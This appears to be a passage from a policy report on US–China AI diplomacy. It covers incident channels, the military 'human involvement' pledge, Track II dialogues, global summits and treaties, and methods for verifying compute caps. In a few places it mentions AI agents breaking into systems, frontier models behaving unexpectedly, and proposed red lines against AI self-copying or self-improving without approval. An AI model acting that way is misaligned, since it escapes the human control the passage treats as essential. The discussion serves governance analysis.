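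| A contact and the time of the next update | A government official and an engineer from the company |

The recipient would have most trouble believing that nobody ordered the intrusion, because a government that had launched a deliberate attack would also call it an accident. A notice would be more convincing if it arrived before the victim complained and contained enough detail to help stop the agents. But that detail might also reveal how the model broke in or how the lab's own defences failed, so officials would be tempted to send as little as possible.

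Bessent said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Officials have not published how serious an incident must be, how quickly a side must send a warning, or which agencies would send and receive it. They also haven't said publicly what a warning must contain, whether the recipient may use it to justify sanctions, or whether an incident in a third country counts.

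By comparison, governments adopted a convention on reporting nuclear accidents five months after the Chernobyl accident in April 1986. It lists what a country must report, such as the accident's time, place and likely cause. The United States and China both joined it.

Xiao suggests that events such as unexpected behaviour by frontier models, large AI failures in critical infrastructure and newly found vulnerabilities might deserve a warning. Because neither government has much in-house expertise yet, Xiao would begin by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, who could call each other in doubtful cases while negotiators were still debating thresholds.

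### What "involved" means

Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he and Xi had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails" and reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

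The only specific promise came from Bessent, who told CNBC on November 20 that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions (AsiaOne/Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement.

In China's account, according to Thorbecke, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Xi had already used that phrase in July, in a speech about AI in general at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. China's account is compatible with Bessent's, but it doesn't confirm that Xi made a promise about military operations. Bessent may have reported the conversation accurately, or he may have turned a familiar Chinese slogan into something more definite.

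Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". Later in the interview he spoke only of launching a "major military operation". If a commander approved an attack in the morning and drones then chose their own targets for ten hours, the attack would comply with his last version but not his first, because a human was involved in launching it but not in the later decisions to strike.

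"Involved" could mean approving every strike, approving a general plan or having a switch to stop the machine. The word also doesn't specify how much time and information the person needs. An officer who has ten seconds to approve 50 targets is involved, even with only a fifth of a second for each. "Major" is just as vague, since nobody has explained whether it includes attacking a power grid's computers or shooting down one aircraft. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found that neither government had explained how the arrangement would work.

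On a loose reading, both countries' armed forces could carry on as before. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person need not approve each shot. In 2018 China told a United Nations meeting that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition excluded any weapon that people could switch off. Both navies also have guns that can fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. A strict reading of Bessent's first version would rule out these guns, and it is hard to believe that either president intended that.

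The Lima promise is much narrower than the Shenzhen promise, but both governments put it in writing. An official trying to hold the other country to the Shenzhen promise could cite only a television interview.

### Scientists and other go-betweens

American and Chinese scientists, former officials and company staff met during the years when their governments did not. Diplomats call such meetings Track II, or Track 1.5 when serving officials also take part. The Brookings Institution and Xiao's centre at Tsinghua have run talks on AI and international security since 2019. In 2023, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic met Chinese experts privately in Geneva.

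The most specific public results came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings among leading scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao proposed red lines that would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves without human approval and from carrying out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own. In Venice that September, the group called on countries to prepare jointly for AI emergencies.

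It is hard to show how much of this reached the official talks. The incident channel resembles what the scientists had recommended, but officials could have borrowed the idea from nuclear hotlines. There is better evidence that go-betweens played a role. One of Chen's sources said that Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who co-chairs a Track II dialogue on AI, had sounded out Chinese counterparts on American proposals. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister, wrote that participants had discussed guardrails at a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in late August, three weeks before Bessent's talks.

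Unofficial participants can test an idea without committing their governments, so a failed proposal embarrasses nobody. They can also discuss technical details that a trade negotiator would not understand, but they can't order a lab to report an accident. Xiao says Chinese and American researchers now have fewer chances to meet, and that some need assurance that attending a meeting won't make later travel or academic exchanges harder. Xiao suggests meeting online or in other countries.

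### Why none of this became binding

There is no public sign that either government asked for a binding agreement. Both wanted to show that they could manage a dangerous technology, and talks let them do this without restricting their companies. Several disagreements would also have made a treaty hard to reach.

The Americans wanted to talk mainly about cyberattacks, dangerous users and the copying of American models. China wanted the talks to support the wider relationship, and it wanted the United Nations to have the central role in AI governance. Guo repeated this position in a Xinhua report of September 28, 2026. According to Stan, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote after the Washington summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Xiao criticises Beijing too, for not publishing its own agenda, which let the Americans shape most of the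 discussion.

Distrust affected even technical matters. Anthropic gave no Chinese institution access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing software, and Dario Amodei refused a Chinese think tank's request. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators claimed Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the AI race. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, Bessent called Chinese models "dangerous" and spoke of their use in cyberattacks.

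Chip controls repeatedly interrupted the talks. The Biden administration tightened them about two weeks after the Lima meeting, and the Trump administration issued its rule on remote access to chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting. On the day the rule was issued, China's foreign ministry criticised "closed and exclusive" groups in AI when a reporter asked about a declaration by the United States and nine other countries, according to the business news service Yicai (2026). Xiao wants governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but supporters of the controls see no reason to delay them for talks that have produced no limits on Chinese AI.

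American reluctance to regulate was another obstacle. Washington could hardly promise China that American labs would test every frontier model before release while its own review remained voluntary. Trump had said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China has stricter domestic rules but doesn't always want more. Chen reports that China signed the Carolina Principles, an American-backed text that discourages AI-specific regulation.

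The lack of technical experts is a weaker explanation, because a government that wanted a serious agreement could bring them in, though it does help explain why the existing promises are vague. Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which company engineers and university researchers understand the most advanced systems, while governments have the power to manage a crisis. Trade negotiators can agree that there should be a channel, but they need engineers to decide which behaviour by an AI agent should trigger a call.

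### Are modest exchanges enough?

MacCarthy and Schonander think the talks should stay modest. They want specialists from key agencies to meet regularly about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable AI that could damage critical infrastructure. Each side would share how it tests for these dangers and keeps models under control, without asking for anything in return. In this "parallel" approach, a term they take from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, neither country would wait for the other before making its own systems safer.

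MacCarthy and Schonander would exclude export controls, open-weight releases and Chinese access to American models from the talks, so people who disagree about those subjects could still support the dialogue. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, wants tighter export controls but doesn't think they rule out cooperation on safety. A technical exchange also needs no Senate vote or inspectors. MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open the possibility of red lines once there is some trust.

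McGuire nonetheless wants more from the talks, including some limits on Chinese AI development and modest limits on American capabilities. Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, thinks the two governments could agree on red lines for AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, autonomous military escalation and model theft, and told Reuters in September that "it is now or never."

The case for going further than exchanging methods is that a lab can know how to test a model properly and still skip the tests when a rival is close behind. In the assurance game, where each side will hold back only if it expects the other to, regular meetings might make each government more hopeful about the other's restraint. But if neither can check, that hope could disappear when the next surprising model appears. Exchanging methods also doesn't change what a country gains by racing alone.

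The record gives some support to both views. The Geneva exchange was modest, yet no second official session followed for 28 months, which suggests that low ambitions don't protect a dialogue from changes of government and trade disputes. But no bolder proposal has produced anything, and the Lima promise came from the kind of parallel statement that MacCarthy and Schonander recommend.

Their approach suits accidents like the one at Hugging Face better than it suits the race itself. It would let either side make contact outside scheduled meetings when something urgent happened, so the incident channel fits their plan. Such a channel might have stopped a similar break-in in China from turning into a crisis, but only OpenAI's own decision or a rule that applied to it could have made the company isolate its models more securely.

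Governments can reasonably build trust through small steps before they discuss limits if dangerous capabilities are ten years away, but if they are two years away, a dialogue that takes months to arrange each meeting will probably be too slow. Negotiators who demanded limits immediately, however, might lose the channel as well, and with it the one measure that could help in the next accident.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. There they could name the channel's contact points and order a test message, neither of which requires a treaty or any concession on chips. If they fail to do even this, it will be hard to argue that small steps are producing progress.

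## Global summits, UN bodies and treaties

The United States and China also discuss AI with other governments at summits, in United Nations bodies and in treaty talks. By early December 2026, none of these forums had bound either country to a limit on frontier AI.

| Forum or text | United States | China | Binding? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed | No | Frontier AI |
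| Seoul ministerial statement, 2024 | Signed | Attended but did not sign | No | Frontier AI |
| Paris statement, 2025 | Refused | Signed | No | AI in general |
| New Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed | No | AI in general |
| Two UN General Assembly resolutions, 2024 | Led one, co-sponsored the other | Led one, co-sponsored the other | No | Civilian AI |
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | Voted against appointing the panel | Supports both | No | Civilian AI, including frontier models |
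| World AI Cooperation Organization, 2026 | Not a member | Founder | Founding agreement only | Cooperation and access |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Signed but not ratified | Not signed | Yes, for parties | AI and human rights |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons, 2026 | Takes part | Takes part | Undecided | Military AI |
| Responsible military AI declaration, 2026 | Refused | Refused | No | Military AI |

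### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to study the risks together and keep meeting. They also backed an international scientific report on AI safety, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead.

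The second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a limit on frontier AI. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu, promised to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own thresholds, and nobody could penalise it for ignoring them. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they wanted to develop shared thresholds before the next summit. China attended but did not sign their statement.

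France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, and US Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, which set no shared risk thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign for different reasons. Britain complained that the text dealt too little with national security.

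India's AI Impact Summit, in February 2026, focused even more on investment. Two Indian conglomerates announced plans to spend on AI and data centres, Reliance $110 billion and Adani $100 billion. More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the final declaration, but its measures were voluntary.

The change of subject partly followed the change of government in Washington, but it also reflected which countries were attending. Most have no frontier developer to restrain, and their governments reasonably care more about getting access to AI and attracting investors. The United States and China both signed the texts at Bletchley and in New Delhi, which did not require either country to change what its companies were doing.

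### Two resolutions, a panel and a dialogue

In 2024 the United States and China each led a UN General Assembly resolution on AI and co-sponsored the other's, and the Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, in March, promoted safe and trustworthy AI for development and called on states not to use systems that could not comply with human rights law. The Chinese one, in July, aimed to help poorer countries build skills and infrastructure. It also encouraged a "non-discriminatory business environment", a phrase Beijing can cite against export controls. Washington could accept that wording because the resolution is not binding. Neither resolution covers military AI.

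In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve for three years and report annually on the evidence about AI's risks and benefits, but they may not tell governments what to do. The Dialogue brings together governments, companies and researchers, with sessions planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. It ends with a summary by its co-chairs, not a negotiated text.

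A scientific report that both governments trust could still affect the race. If they accept the same evidence of danger, they are more likely to share the fear that makes mutual restraint easier. But the panel's mandate excludes military uses, which are among the hardest for rivals to judge.

### American objections to UN-led governance

In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, although two of the 40 experts are American. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. A week later in New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI."

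Serious arguments support this position. Most UN members have no frontier developers, so they would be voting on rules that would mainly bind other countries. Authoritarian governments could use a global body to make censorship and surveillance look legitimate. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape international standards for facial recognition. UN negotiations are also slow, while companies release new models every few months. And a weakly policed rule might restrain the United States more than China, because American courts and journalists are freer to expose violations.

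These arguments are stronger against a powerful UN regulator than against the bodies that exist. The scientific panel can't stop a company from training a model. The UN could hardly force rules on the United States either, since the country can veto binding Security Council resolutions and decline to join a treaty. The United States has long accepted aviation standards written in a UN agency, because planes cross borders and common rules help American airlines. By voting almost alone, it also made it easier for China to present itself as the UN's partner.

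### China's organisation in Shanghai

China announced its Global AI Governance Action Plan on July 26, 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI plan. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the thirteen-point text stresses cooperation between many countries on AI safety and infrastructure. It is not binding. Premier Li Qiang presented it together with a proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

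A year later, on July 16, 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish WAICO. Ten of them are in Africa and 12 in Asia, and the others include Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Indonesia were also among the founders. Eight more countries signed at the end of the month, bringing the total to 37. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists them as Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica.

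The members took on few known duties. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) lists general aims, such as promoting cooperation and keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair", but mentions no duty to test models, report accidents or limit training. Stan calls the agreement a treaty, the usual way to create an intergovernmental organisation. Such a treaty can bind members to the organisation's rules without restricting their AI.

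WAICO's practical work is also at an early stage. Chinese foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said in 2025 that it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reported after the signing that WAICO's leadership and governance were not yet settled. The most concrete offer to developing countries at the Shanghai conference was 5,000 places on AI training courses, which Tsinghua University's CISS (2026) mentions alongside WAICO's launch.

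Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the Global South, and many developing countries have reason to want a forum where they have a say. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. He called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 governance initiative and said that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

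The organisation also serves Chinese interests. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) describes Beijing as wanting to set the rules for AI as its models catch up with American ones. Countries whose officials train on Chinese systems and follow guidelines drafted in Shanghai may find Chinese products easier to buy. PolicyCN's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's view, which contrasts an inclusive Chinese path with an American one of export controls and exclusive groups. The contrast has some basis, since the United States has exclusive ventures such as the supply-chain initiative Pax Silica, but it omits Beijing's own export restrictions.

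WAICO could become more important if its members later agreed on rules for safety tests or incident reports. Those rules would apply to Chinese labs, which make most of the world's best open-weight models, but not to any American lab.

### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is the one treaty that sets binding rules for governing AI in general. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. *Western Powers Sign AI Treaty* reports that the convention opened for signature in September 2024 and that the first signatories included the EU, Britain and the United States. Canada, Japan, Switzerland and Ukraine signed in 2025.

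The convention needed five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU began its approval in June 2025, when the European Commission submitted a proposal for a Council decision (*Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision*, 2025). The United States signed the convention under Biden but has not ratified it. China took no part in the negotiations and could join only by invitation, which any existing party could block.

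The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) requires parties to ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties must assess AI systems' risks, give people ways to challenge harmful decisions, and consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. A government can apply these duties directly to private companies or address the risks from their AI in another suitable way. Negotiators added this choice largely to keep the support of the United States and other countries.

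The exemptions matter more for the race. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, though it must still respect international law and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also exempts most research and development, unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A company could therefore train a very dangerous model and keep it inside the lab without most of the convention's rules applying.

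Even so, the convention can legally bind governments, unlike anything the summits produced. A country can use it to justify a domestic AI law, and its parties will meet regularly to review how they are carrying it out. Its negotiators did not try to write an arms control treaty.

### The fight over one verb in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. An autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

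Campaigners had already complained at the previous review conference, in 2021, that Washington and Moscow were using the rule to "hold the majority of states hostage", according to the Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons*. Guterres wanted a binding agreement by 2026. In March 2026 the chair of the expert talks, Robert in den Bosch, said this deadline would realistically be missed and warned that some countries might write a treaty elsewhere, according to Al-Monitor (2026). ThePrint reported that his group was working on a draft that called for "context appropriate human judgment and control". This wording lets each government decide what suits the context.

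The review conference met in Geneva from November 16, 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recorded how delegates weakened the proposal over the week:

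| Time | Proposed task for the next talks |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate", or perhaps only "consider and formulate" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mainly to set out existing law |
| Saturday, about 2:00 a.m. | Negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Final text | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

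Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" because its delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Under the final mandate, experts have 2027 and 2028 to write the text, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding.

Accounts of the American role differ. Løvold, of Lex International, which campaigns for stronger international law, blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text. But diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans were looking for a compromise while Russia was deliberately stalling, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). These accounts can both be true, because the United States preferred voluntary norms and suggested taking five years to settle a mandate, so it could seek agreement on a weak text while opposing a strong one.

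The Guardian also listed China among the countries that supported a new protocol or were willing to accept one. Accepting one would commit China to little if it kept its 2018 definition, which excludes weapons that people can switch off. Because Russia objected, China did not have to say what it would accept.

Russia argued that existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws do require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapons they use. Supporters of a new treaty reply that governments wrote these rules for human decisions and that it is unclear who is responsible when a machine selects the wrong target. Both sides can be right about current law, since a general duty may apply to a new weapon without specifying how much a commander must supervise it.

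The conference chair, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Negotiators told NPR (*Killer robots*, 2026) that the agreement was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. That is a low standard, but the expert talks' old mandate had expired, and without a new one the talks might not have continued.

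Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could now turn to the UN General Assembly, which is more flexible than the CCW because, as Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren't Waiting* points out, a majority there can start negotiations. Willing states could also hold their own conference, as they did for the 1997 landmine ban. The United States, Russia and China never joined that ban, and several European countries have recently left it because they fear Russia. A similar treaty could make autonomous weapons less acceptable and restrain smaller armies, but it would not bind the countries most able to build them.

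### Who declined to sign on military AI

A separate series of summits, on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers a wider range of uses, such as intelligence analysis and advice to commanders. Its texts are voluntary. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the second, in Seoul in 2024, and neither country signed the third, in Spain in February 2026. Russia and Israel also refused to sign the third, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. Only 35 of the 85 countries present signed it.

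The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrict what they could do against adversaries. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official quoted by CIGI, warned after the summit that multilateral talks risked losing touch with what armed forces were doing. The countries with the least experience of military AI could end up writing rules that the countries using it ignore. But waiting for the main military powers lets them decide whether there are any rules.

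The United States also launched its own political declaration on military AI in 2023. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, though China has not. The declaration commits governments to test military AI and train the people who use it, but leaves them free to decide which systems to build.

### Why overlapping forums have produced no limit

Suppose an American or Chinese defence agency paid a company to train a frontier model for hacking. The UN scientific panel covers only civilian AI. The Council of Europe convention exempts defence, and China could not easily join it. The autonomous weapons talks concern machines that select and attack targets, so a hacking model would probably fall outside them. Both powers refused to sign the REAIM declaration in Spain, and WAICO has announced no limits. The project could go ahead without breaking the rules of any of these forums.

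Each exemption has a reason, since governments won't discuss secret weapons in front of 192 others and a human rights body has little expertise in missiles. But governments negotiated the exemptions separately, and nobody was responsible for checking what they left uncovered. The most dangerous frontier models may be the ones that intelligence services and armed forces want.

Decision rules are another obstacle. In the CCW, any government can block a text, so the least willing country decides how strong it is. In the General Assembly, a majority can outvote the United States or China but can't bind them. Switching from consensus to majority voting would therefore not hold either power to a limit it had not accepted.

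Rival bids for leadership make agreement even harder. If Washington treats UN governance as a threat and Beijing promotes an organisation in Shanghai, joining either country's project can look like taking sides. Small foreign ministries also have to spread a few AI specialists across many meetings. Yet the two powers supported each other's resolutions in 2024, which suggests that rivalry doesn't rule out a common text but mainly stops them from accepting one that would require concessions.

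The main reason the United States and China have no binding AI rules between them is probably that neither government has wanted a binding limit on its own frontier developers. When Washington and Moscow wanted a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, they used a UN disarmament committee and had a text within a few years. Existing forums could likewise produce an AI treaty if Washington and Beijing brought them an agreement.

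### When voluntary rules become law

Supporters of the summits reply that this judges them too early. Non-binding rules, often called soft law, have come before many treaties. In 1963 the General Assembly called on countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, and four years later the Outer Space Treaty made this binding. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency published voluntary guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents. After Chernobyl the following year, these guidelines helped negotiators complete a convention within months.

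Soft law gives officials time to agree on definitions and learn which promises are practical. Governments can also build on it when an accident makes them willing to act. The AI summits have already contributed to binding law in the United States. In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks, and 16 months later California required large frontier developers to do so. Because the companies had volunteered to do this, it was harder for them to call the requirement unworkable.

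But the Californian law omits the most demanding part of the Seoul promise, that a company would not develop a model whose risks it could not control. Publishing a document is much easier for a company than giving up a model. The autonomous weapons talks also show that voluntary principles may not lead to binding rules. In 2019 CCW members endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, but seven years later they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Governments can also use a voluntary text to avoid a binding one, by arguing that they are already dealing with the problem.

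Voluntary rules for space quickly became binding because both superpowers wanted to ban bombs in orbit and neither had much use for them. Rules on nuclear accidents also became binding quickly, because Chernobyl had just spread radioactive material across Europe and countries only had to promise to share information. An agreement on AI incidents would be fairly similar to these cases. A limit on training frontier models would be much less similar, because each power still expects to gain from training them.

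## What a verifiable US–China agreement would require

If Washington and Beijing wanted a binding limit on frontier models, they would have to agree on what to limit, who would check, what would happen after a breach, and how the terms could change or end. Researchers have worked out possible answers in some detail. Their work suggests that the two countries could learn to monitor each other's large data centres, but that small sites, military computers and research would be much harder.

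### What negotiators would have to decide

An agreement could limit training compute, dangerous capabilities, research or military uses. Compute is the easiest to measure, because it depends only on how many chips ran, how fast and for how long. But it is a rough guide to danger, since developers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. A limit on capabilities such as hacking would address what governments fear more directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. Fixed capability limits also go out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews treaty proposals, including one from the campaign group PauseAI that covers models expected to exceed GPT-4, which was released in 2023.

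Limits on military AI raise a different problem, because a narrow military system may need few chips and armed forces would run it in places closed to foreign inspectors.

It is also unclear who would do the checking. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither country has an agency with clear authority to judge the risks of frontier models. Several American agencies are competing to lead the voluntary review that Trump ordered in June 2026, and at least eight Chinese bodies, including the armed forces, have a stake in the subject. The two governments could create a joint inspectorate, rely on their own intelligence services, or do both.

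If one power cheated, the other could impose sanctions, but its main response would be to stop complying too. That would work only if it learned of the breach early enough to recover.

### A ladder from notices to a halt

The two governments could start with steps that cost them little:

| Step | What each government would accept | What the other could check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notices | Prompt warnings about accidents | Test messages, and accidents it discovers itself |
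| Safety work in parallel | Stricter testing at home and an exchange of methods | Little beyond what it is shown |
| Advance notice of large training runs | Disclosure of major sites and projects | Satellite images and occasional visits |
| Shared testing | Agreed tests before release | Whether the tested model is the one in use |
| A cap on training | No run above a set size | Chips and what they are doing |
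| A halt | No more capable models, and limits on research | Chips, their uses and researchers' work |

The first two steps need no inspectors, but they wouldn't stop either country from training any AI model. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls parallel safety work "modest and pragmatic but vital".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a longer path. The two leaders would first issue a joint declaration, including a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or elections. Later, the governments would exchange confidential yearly reports on their most important AI systems and announce major training runs in advance. They would test verification methods before any cap took effect, so that an early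 failure would be less dangerous.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also leads to a pause, but a temporary one. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal for the two countries to regulate frontier AI jointly. According to Gan's summary of the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), they reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and restart in 2040. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), went straight to a worldwide moratorium above a compute limit.

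### The draft treaty from MIRI

Scher, Abecassis and their two co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. They want to prevent its development, possibly for decades, while people go on using existing models. Their draft sets these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
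| Training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, together | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

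The treaty's ceiling on training compute is low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 models had passed the ceiling by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it low because nobody knows how large a training run has to be to become dangerous, and because better methods will make small runs more powerful. The treaty's technical staff could exempt safe uses such as medical AI and self-driving cars.

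A council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its only initial members. Both would have to approve any decision, and each could veto the technical staff. In an emergency, the staff could change a threshold immediately, but only for 30 days. Taiwan could accept inspections under a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear sites.

A government accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then call for sanctions or order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. As a last resort, a country could sabotage or bomb a project if it had credible evidence that the project was heading for superintelligence.

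The council's consensus rule seriously weakens this procedure because it would let China and the United States each block inspections on their own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a country has no right to refuse a short-notice inspection, although no member has ever requested one. If one of the two powers used its veto under MIRI's draft, the other would have to accept the uncertainty, withdraw, or act alone against a nuclear-armed state.

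The agreement would have no end date, but a review conference would meet every three years. A country could leave after 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Before leaving, it would have to give up or disable its large groups of chips. Neither superpower seems likely to do this, since a government that had decided to leave would probably want those chips more than ever.

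A person could accept MIRI's view of the danger and still reject the treaty. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) examines a similar treaty proposed alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose authors also work at MIRI. It finds that the book's case that superintelligence would be catastrophic is much fuller than its case that a treaty is the best response and that governments must adopt it now.

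### Six layers of verification

Inspectors would have to establish whether the declared data centres did the work their owners reported, whether that work followed the rules, whether those data centres also did unreported work, and whether any other data centres were undeclared. A party that wanted to cheat would need to defeat only one of these checks, and would choose the weakest.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of checks, each of which could in principle answer all four questions:

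| Layer | What it could detect | What it could expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | False or missing records of a chip's work | Everything the chip does, unless encryption limits inspectors to a pass or fail | Basic versions exist, but states could probably defeat them |
| Taps on the links between chips | Data traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Model weights and data, unless the device is sealed | Needs development, but could work with existing chips |
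| Sensors for power use and similar signals | More computing than the owner declared | Little from the sensors, but code and data when inspectors rerun a sample | Needs development and secure computers that both sides trust |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any violation an insider knows about | Whatever else the insider knows | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Any violation, through inconsistent answers | Company or military secrets if questions stray | Could start soon |
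| National intelligence | Any violation, including secret sites | Whatever spies find, relevant or not | In use now |

Combining layers of verification makes a violation more likely to be caught. If three independent layers each had a 50% chance of catching one, all three would miss it one time in eight. But the layers may not be independent, since a small, loyal team could defeat both interviews and whistleblower programmes.

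The chip-based methods would let inspectors check whether a company had followed the rules without seeing its secrets. In confidential computing, for example, a chip runs only a program that both sides have approved, and releases only the agreed result. Nvidia and Huawei have announced or built versions of this, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. But a government with skilled hackers and physical control of the chips might fake the result or steal the other side's test. Scher and colleagues estimate that chip features able to resist a capable state would take two to five years.

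A simpler method is for inspectors to let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate freely among themselves but give each group only a slow connection to the outside. This would hinder the training of large models, which requires chips to constantly exchange huge amounts of data, but would still allow companies to run finished text models, whose chips need to send out much less. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider this promising because it needs only small changes to existing equipment and no access to the company's code. Better methods of training across distant sites would make it less effective.

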